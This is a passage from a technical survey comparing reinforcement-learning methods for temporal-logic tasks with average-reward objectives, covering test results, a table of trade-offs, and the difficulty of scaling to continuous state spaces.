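They tested the method on seven models with 2 to 28 states, whose products had between 8 and 896 states. In every case, the agent learned to satisfy the task with probability one within two seconds of training. The average reward was 0.999 in a two-state model much like {w, c}, where the optimum is 1. In the other six models, where they give the optimum as 0, the average reward was between −0.100 and 0.004. Since no policy can exceed the optimum, the small positive values are presumably measurement error.

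These tests used β = 0.05 by default, which would limit the reward in {w, c} to 0.909. Reaching 0.999 there would require a β of about 0.0005, or one that shrinks as the agent runs. None of these tests included a discounted method, so the comparison between averaging and discounting covers only the satisfaction probability.

### What each method gives up

| | Křetínský and colleagues | Voloshin and colleagues | Kazemi and colleagues |
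|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | one endless run | simulator | one endless run |
| Known in advance | possible transitions and a lower bound on their probabilities | a lower bound on nonzero probabilities | that every state is reachable from every other |
| Tasks | parity conditions that can hold with probability one | any LTL formula | absolute liveness properties |
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | within ε_φ of the optimum, with probability 1 − δ | highest possible, in the limit |
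| Reward or cost | within ε of the best in the final component, with probability 1 − γ | within ε_V of the best value, with probability 1 − δ | within ε of the best, in the limit |
| Parameters that depend on the model | none beyond the lower bound | V̄, and λ if average cost comes first | β and the penalties |

Only the simulator method can handle the choice at s in the example model, where every action is irreversible and the designer may want the agent to learn how likely each outcome is. But the simulator has to be accurate. If it leaves out a rare transition to d, the agent can't discover the omission, however many samples it draws.

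If an agent has to learn on the real machine, knowing which transitions are possible protects it both during and after learning. Kazemi and colleagues' agent doesn't know them, so it has to learn by making mistakes. This is acceptable for a robot that can always drive back to its charging station, but not for one that could fall down the stairs.

### Beyond small finite models

All these methods store separate numbers for each state and action, which is impossible when the state includes a camera image or a continuous position. Voloshin and colleagues divided Mountain Car's positions and speeds into 32 ranges each, giving 1,024 cells. When the agent samples an action in a cell, the simulator first picks a random position and speed within that cell. The probability of a transition is therefore the share of the starting cell from which the action leads to the new cell. This share can be tiny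 if the action leads there only from a corner of the starting cell, so a useful lower bound on the probabilities may be hard to find. A finer grid also gives the agent more cells to sample.

The usual alternative is to approximate the table with a neural network. Kazemi and colleagues cite an argument that average reward suits this better than discounting. If the network can't represent every policy, one policy may have a higher discounted value than another from some states and a lower one from others, so it is unclear which is better. In a connected model, the best average reward is the same from every starting state. But Kazemi and colleagues did not test their method with a neural network. They leave such approximations to future work, as do Voloshin and colleagues. Kazemi and colleagues also survey methods for continuous states, but these use discounted rewards to learn a temporal-logic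 task and don't include average reward as a second objective.

Larger models also make it harder to check what an agent has learned. When Kazemi and colleagues tuned their parameters for the comparison with discounted methods, they used a model checker to confirm that the resulting policies were optimal. A model checker needs the transition probabilities, which a designer doesn't have when the environment is truly unknown.
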